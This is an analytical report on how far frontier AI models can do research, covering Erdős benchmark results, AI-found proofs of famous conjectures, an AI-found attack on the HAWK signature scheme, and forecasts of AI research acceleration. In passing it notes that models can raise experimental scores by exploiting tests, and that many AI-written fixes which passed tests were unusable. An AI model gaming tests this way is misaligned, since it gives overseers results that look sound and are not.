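GPT-6 Astra found two solutions and its predecessor found none, a difference that could easily be luck. If the two models were equally good, Astra would still find both solutions a quarter of the time.

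Repeat attempts make luck a less likely explanation. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, each time for less than $300. Excluding the benchmark run, which drew attention to these two problems, it solved them in five of five attempts and three of three. GPT-5.6 Sol failed its one attempt at each. Adding Sol's attempts to Astra's repeats gives one failure in six attempts at problem 74 and one in four at problem 126. If the two models were equally good, the chance that the failure was Sol's would be one in six for problem 74 and one in four for problem 126, or about one in 24 for both. Epoch AI varied the budget and the agent's setup in the repeats, so the calculation is approximate, but it suggests that Astra can solve problems that Sol can't.

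The two zeros for Claude are much less informative. A model that could solve 2% of such problems would still solve none of the 68 about a quarter of the time, so Fable 5.1 could be better than Fable 5 even though both scored zero. The requirement to write proofs in Lean may also hide progress. An OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture with an 18-page written proof, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

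More computing helped too. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more problems, at $363 to $1,384 per solution. But Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all its attempts, mostly on ones that failed, compared with about $20,000 on the benchmark run.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by October 29. Many came from a large set of proofs that OpenAI released that month. Outside groups don't have to follow the benchmark's budget or use its scaffold, so we can't tell how much of this jump came from better models.

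### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

The most famous results of 2026 are more impressive than the benchmark scores, but they are worse at isolating the model's contribution. One is the proof of a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about whether quantum computers can be exponentially faster on random inputs. They had reduced this to a question about polynomials whose variables are bits, each 0 or 1. The influence of a bit is the squared change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs:

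Inf*ᵢ*(*f*) = average of (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with bit *i* flipped))²

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example *f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃. Flipping bit 4 always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping bit 1 changes the value by 0.2, but only when bit 2 is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The conjecture is that in any polynomial whose values stay between 0 and 1, however many bits it has, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, where *v* is the variance and *d* is the degree.

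This applies to quantum computing because if a quantum computer reads its input *T* times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T*. An ordinary computer can repeatedly read the most influential remaining bit until the polynomial hardly varies. This takes relatively few steps because an influential bit always exists. A quantum computer therefore can't be exponentially faster at answering yes-or-no questions about most random inputs.

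The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran copies of a non-public Anthropic model in its own research system. The system completed a proof on the third day of the run and later improved the result twice. PSI credits the system with finding the proof, although the argument builds on ideas from several mathematicians. The final version passed verification in Lean, and four specialists who had proved a special case in August read the proof and wrote an exposition of it.

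In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he doesn't know what role PSI's system played compared with the model. He was surprised that the conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October release and assumed that OpenAI had tried it. Even if he is right, the model that failed was another company's, in a different system. To measure how much the new model contributed, PSI would have to run an older Claude model in the same system for the same length of time.

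### The Riemann hypothesis

An earlier model did fail to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) described the failed attempt, which was made by an unreleased research version of Claude. Mathematicians had known that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Anthropic reports that Claude's attempt led to a partial result that raised this to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved.

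On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after test on a famous problem, but other things could have changed besides the model. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge steered Claude towards adapting an argument that had worked for a related problem, and Claude did much of the technical work. He also recognised that one of OpenAI's October arguments used a related method, so he and Claude could draw on research that did not exist in August. The August model might have got further with the same help.

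The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, and Alpöge released no readable paper with it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof, so it is unlikely to have passed because of a bug in Lean itself.

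### The attack on HAWK

HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that could resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Finding it took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, so halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, cuts the number of steps an attack needs from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 quintillion.

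Even 2⁶⁴ steps is an enormous computation, so experts would have to judge such an attack by analyzing it. HAWK's designers evidently found the attack convincing. They withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

Mythos Preview and the researcher found something that human cryptographers had missed in two years of reviewing HAWK. But the result doesn't show whether an earlier Claude model would have failed with the same researcher and budget.

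### Why cheap checking matters

All these problems have answers that are much easier to check than to find, which makes it worthwhile to search on a huge scale. Suppose that each attempt costs *c*, checking it costs *k*, and a share *q* of attempts succeed. The expected cost of one correct result is:

(*c* + *k*) / *q*

If an attempt costs $300 and 2% of attempts succeed, a correct result costs $15,000 on average when checking is free. If checking each attempt takes $2,000 of an expert's time, a correct result costs $115,000.

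An unreliable check can be even worse than an expensive one. The Automated Reviewer accepts about half of the papers that a conference would reject. If only 2% of a system's papers deserved acceptance, about 3% of those the reviewer accepted would deserve it, so generating thousands of papers and keeping the accepted ones would hardly help. Lean, by contrast, almost never accepts a wrong proof.

A reliable check is also useful in training, because a developer can reward a model for every proof that Lean accepts and doesn't have to pay anyone to read the proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

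Experimental research only partly meets that condition. A machine learning experiment gives a score, but the score is noisy, may take hours of computing to obtain, and can go up because the model exploited the test. The lessons from mathematics therefore apply best to problems such as making a program faster, where tests are quick and fairly hard to cheat. They apply much less to medicine, where it can take years to find out whether an idea works.

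Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. The Lean check therefore confirms the theorem but not the written proof that people will read.

### Proofs without understanding

Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. In October 2026, after a burst of work on Siegel zeroes (possible exceptions to a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis), Tao invited people to explore the new arguments with AI (*An experimental AI-math challenge*, 2026). He wanted AI to "enhance the human understanding of mathematics, rather than substitute for it". According to Torres, Tao later ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were, and placed the Riemann proof last because it existed only in Lean.

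In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest essay on Tao's blog, Cohn (2026) argues that understanding matters even to people who only want answers, because without it they can't work out which questions to ask.

Review scores can miss an important result as well as reward a worthless one. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a good example of a result they could miss. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even a slightly better approximate answer is infeasible to compute. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Aaronson (2026) quotes her in *The Mathocalypse* and notes that the proof has a Lean certificate. A reviewer who judged only the manuscript might well have rejected it.

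One reply to Tao is that people can come to understand a proof after it is found, and that AI can help them. The exposition of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof was available within days of the announcement. The Riemann proof has been harder to understand. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a 265-page guide to it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he describes the guide as a work in progress. The guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses and doesn't fully prove any of them.

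Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests giving "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that new proofs have traditionally earned. This would encourage the work that Tao values, but by suggesting it Sanderson concedes Tao's point that a proof and an explanation are separate achievements. Newer models may be getting better at finding proofs without improving as quickly at explaining them.

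### What this means for the three limiting views

Models have produced long mathematical arguments that are correct at every step, so it is now hard to argue that scientific reasoning limits AI-generated research in mathematics. That remains plausible for experimental science. A model can use Lean to find out when a step in a proof fails, but an experimenter has no equivalent for deciding whether the evidence is strong enough. GPT-6 Astra solved Erdős problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, yet it often disagreed with experts about the Alzheimer's data.

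The evidence on search and orchestration is mixed. Astra solved two problems that its predecessor couldn't in the same scaffold, and most of OpenAI's October results reportedly needed only a single prompt. Better models can therefore make great progress without a more elaborate scaffold. A single prompt can still set off a very long search, so the October results may have required a lot of computing. The additional attempts on the Erdős problems also suggest that a larger search finds more.

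The results least weaken the view that research judgement sets the limit, because people chose all of these problems. Epoch AI also relied on mathematicians' opinions to sort another collection of unsolved problems by significance (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). The models do seem to have become better at choosing an approach. Moshkovitz writes that the Unique Games proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can only recombine familiar methods. But Subhash Khot had already proposed the conjecture, and none of these results tests whether a model could have recognised that it was worth proposing.

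## How far can the trend be extended?

The forecast in the *Nature* article combines two predictions: that base models will keep improving, and that research papers will improve with them. The evidence for the first is strong, at least for the next year or two. The second depends on which parts of research the models get better at.

### Will the models keep improving?

In November 2026, OpenAI published a direct record of its progress. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen:

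loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that this measure is the key to understanding how AI advances.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in computing reduces loss by less than the last.

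The steep line covers less than a year and may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, which would make the acceleration a one-off catch-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

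A more basic problem is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's falling loss curve and pointed out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. The gains it misses can be large. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149.

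Both of those models took part in the release-date experiment. OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, and four of the five OpenAI models in the experiment come from that period. If their papers improved, pretraining probably contributed little. The recent fall in loss is therefore a new source of progress, and nobody has measured how much it improves the papers.

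Epoch AI tracks overall ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The best score rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning training and by 14 points a year once reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The index includes all eleven models from the *Nature* experiment, from GPT-3.5 Turbo at under 120 to o3 at 147, so The AI Scientist's makers could plot their review scores against it instead of against dates. By the summer of 2026, the best models had passed 160, well above the range in which anyone has tested the trend.

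Progress also depends on what a test requires. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of ability and found it in three. The exception was a machine learning test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page to which the blogger still adds, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later. If so, progress may stay fast without getting faster still. That would be enough for the first prediction, which needs models to keep improving but doesn't need them to accelerate.

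### Longer tasks

The AI Scientist's makers cited a different trend, in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the number of hours a human expert would need for a task that the model should have a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the model works.

The *Nature* team relied on METR's finding that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The newer rate multiplies the horizon by about ten in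 a year, compared with about 3.3 at the older rate.

Participants in the study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang needed an average of 103 hours to carry out one research idea. Starting from 40 hours, the horizon would reach 103 hours in about five months at the newer rate and in nearly ten at the older one. But the participants didn't choose their ideas, so even if the extrapolation is right, it applies to carrying out a project and not to choosing one.

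Each model's time horizon is less certain than the rate at which horizons are growing. METR (2026) disclosed in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the human times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

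The doublings are also not equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The longest horizon was already about five hours at the start of 2026, so all the doublings since then lie beyond the easy range.

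So far, extrapolating the trend has produced forecasts that were too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as her 80th percentile. Within two months, she judged that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, although the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours.

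### Does this progress carry over to research?

Most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with internal data from two developers. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its employees' real work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. The ratio has also risen since June, so the horizon on real work has grown more slowly than the chart implies.

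Work that passes a test may still be unusable. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed automatic tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

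METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models were asked to design new AI tests for METR's own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

However, the designs did improve. A year earlier, METR's staff rated every model "clearly below the bar", while Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". This is one of the few signs that newer models are better at proposing research. It conflicts with the results on TASTE, where Claude Opus did not improve from version 4.5 to version 5 even though it rose 12 points on the capabilities index. METR has too few judgement tasks to estimate how fast models are improving at them.

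### A good paper needs several things to go right

A simple model shows how much depends on the slowest ability to improve. Suppose that a good paper needs a good idea, sound execution and clear writing, and that these are independent:

P(good paper) = P(good idea) × P(sound execution) × P(clear writing)

If the probabilities of a good idea, good execution and good writing are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, a system produces a good paper 13.5% of the time. Raising execution to 0.95 almost doubles this to 25.7%. But even with perfect execution and writing, the system can't exceed 30% until its ideas improve.

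The next table extends the example over six invented generations of models, with writing fixed at 0.9. The chance of a good idea stays at 0.3 in one case and rises from 0.26 to 0.60 in the other.

| Generation | Sound execution | Good papers if ideas don't improve | Chance of a good idea, if ideas improve | Good papers if ideas improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.7% | 0.26 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 6.8% | 0.28 | 6.3% |
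| 3 | 0.50 | 13.5% | 0.30 | 13.5% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 21.6% | 0.35 | 25.2% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 25.7% | 0.45 | 38.5% |
| 6 | 0.99 | 26.7% | 0.60 | 53.5% |

Both cases show a steep upward trend over the first three generations, so someone who saw only those generations couldn't tell the cases apart. By the sixth generation, one system produces twice as many good papers as the other. The *Nature* trend could still be in the early, steep stage, since it runs from models that could barely program to models that program well.

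Even with a perfect judge of quality, it would take about 1,000 papers from the fourth generation for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 25.2% and 21.6%. For the fifth generation, about 100 papers would be enough, still far more than each model wrote in the release-date experiment.

On the view that scientific reasoning sets the limit, a paper's conclusion must also follow from its evidence. When Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra judged claims about Alzheimer's disease, they agreed with experts 73% of the time. If the same share of papers had sound main conclusions, the 30% ceiling would drop to 22%.

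A better search can raise the ceiling without a new model. If a scaffold tries two independent ideas for each paper and keeps a good one whenever it finds one, the chance of a good idea rises from 0.3 to 0.51. With three ideas it rises to 0.66. These figures assume that the scaffold can always recognise which idea is good.

The model is too pessimistic if the abilities are linked, because a system that understands why its experiments fail may also propose better ones. Sherburn's results suggest that AI models have become better at choosing experiments. The model is too optimistic if the remaining failures are mostly in the most ambitious projects, because a system could then raise its success rate by attempting only easy projects.

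### The standard moves too

Even a steady rise in quality may not bring more acceptances, because conferences usually accept about the same share of submissions each year. ICLR accepted 32% in 2025. If the quality of submissions follows a bell curve, the threshold is about half a standard deviation above the average. A system whose papers had the same spread but averaged one standard deviation below the average submission would get about 7% accepted.

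If a new model raises the quality of the system's papers by one standard deviation and nobody else improves, the system's acceptance rate goes from 7% to 32%. But human researchers can use the same model. If their papers improve by the same amount, the acceptance threshold rises too, and the system's rate stays at 7%. The Automated Reviewer's scores would show a large improvement in both cases, because its standard doesn't depend on what other people submit.

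Submissions can increase without improving in quality. In November 2026, the public list for STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had 1,665 submissions, despite a new limit of five per author. The two previous editions had about 800 each. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them.

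STOC's threshold for acceptance depends on whether it keeps accepting the same share of papers or the same number. A conference that accepts 200 of 800 papers would have to accept about 416 of 1,665 to keep the same share. If most of the extra papers are weak, that would mean lowering its threshold. If it still accepts only 200, the acceptance rate falls to 12%, and the threshold rises unless every extra paper is worse than the ones it already accepted. Acceptance rates from different years are therefore a poor measure of whether AI-generated papers are improving.

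### Are good ideas becoming harder to find?

Novelty is also a moving standard. Once someone publishes an idea, the next system gets no credit for proposing it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, published in 2020, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb studied the broader problem with a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

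"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that computer chips kept doubling in density about every two years, but that by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher was therefore contributing far less to the growth rate. The paper also found that research productivity had declined in farming and medicine, and estimated that it halves about every 13 years in the US economy as a whole.

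If the same is true of machine learning, an unchanged model's chance of having a good idea in the three-part example would gradually fall. Each new generation would have to improve just to keep that chance at 0.3. AI could also use up the easier ideas more quickly, so a decline that once took 13 years might take two or three.

One objection is that the economists described a world where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, whereas developers can run far more copies of a model within months. If AI multiplied research effort by ten while productivity halved, research output would still rise fivefold.

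But extra labour alone doesn't speed up research in proportion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much would be needed to double the pace of AI progress. Part of that progress comes from larger training runs, so if those grow no faster, better methods have to arrive two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, the speed of discovery is proportional to:

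√(labour × experimental computing)

With computing power held fixed, discovering methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the figure at about ten times, with wide uncertainty, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Some of Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds up their work about twelvefold, which fits this calculation, although people often misjudge their own productivity.

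A METR investigation provides some direct evidence against a severe shortage of ideas. It found that AI capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR as seeing no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. METR withheld much of its evidence at Anthropic's request, so outsiders can't check this. Anthropic can also measure whether a training method works, so the finding may not apply to fields where a good idea is harder to recognise.

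### Forecasts of research itself

Forecasts of what AI will discover vary widely, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. In *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly in how far they expected progress to continue.

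The great discovery that Anthropic's staff expect could be one brilliant result among a million poor ones, or the answer to a question that a person chose, as in the mathematical proofs of 2026. The survey collected their opinions and didn't specify how better models would lead to the discovery. The staff know more than the public about unreleased models, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to work at Anthropic.

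In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, experienced forecasters with excellent records, when AI would reach a much more demanding milestone, outperforming 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports median answers of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it happens this century.

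The milestone covers every occupation, so it depends on the one that is hardest for AI. If research judgement improves slowly, it could delay the date by decades, even while AI makes discoveries in other ways. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results. Its forecast and that of Anthropic's staff could both be correct.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, explicitly models research judgement, which it calls "research taste". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI.

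Their simplest calculation extends the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line and gives July or September 2027. Extending staff estimates of how much AI increases their productivity gives mid-2028. The group also puts the chance that AI can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. A difference in definitions cannot reconcile that estimate with the Forecasting Research Institute's medians.

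These forecasts are very sensitive to new evidence. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance to the pace of progress that the group now believes AI has brought about. In February, Thomas Kwa of METR used a simpler model based on the group's work to predict that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

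The forecast for 2027 depends on a close link between general progress and research taste. In the group's full model, AI typically had the taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Lifland and colleagues got that date by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic. They didn't test whether AI models can recognise a good research question. If the speed-up came mainly from faster programming, or from a one-off improvement in training, the forecasting model would overestimate AI's taste and predict a superhuman researcher too early.
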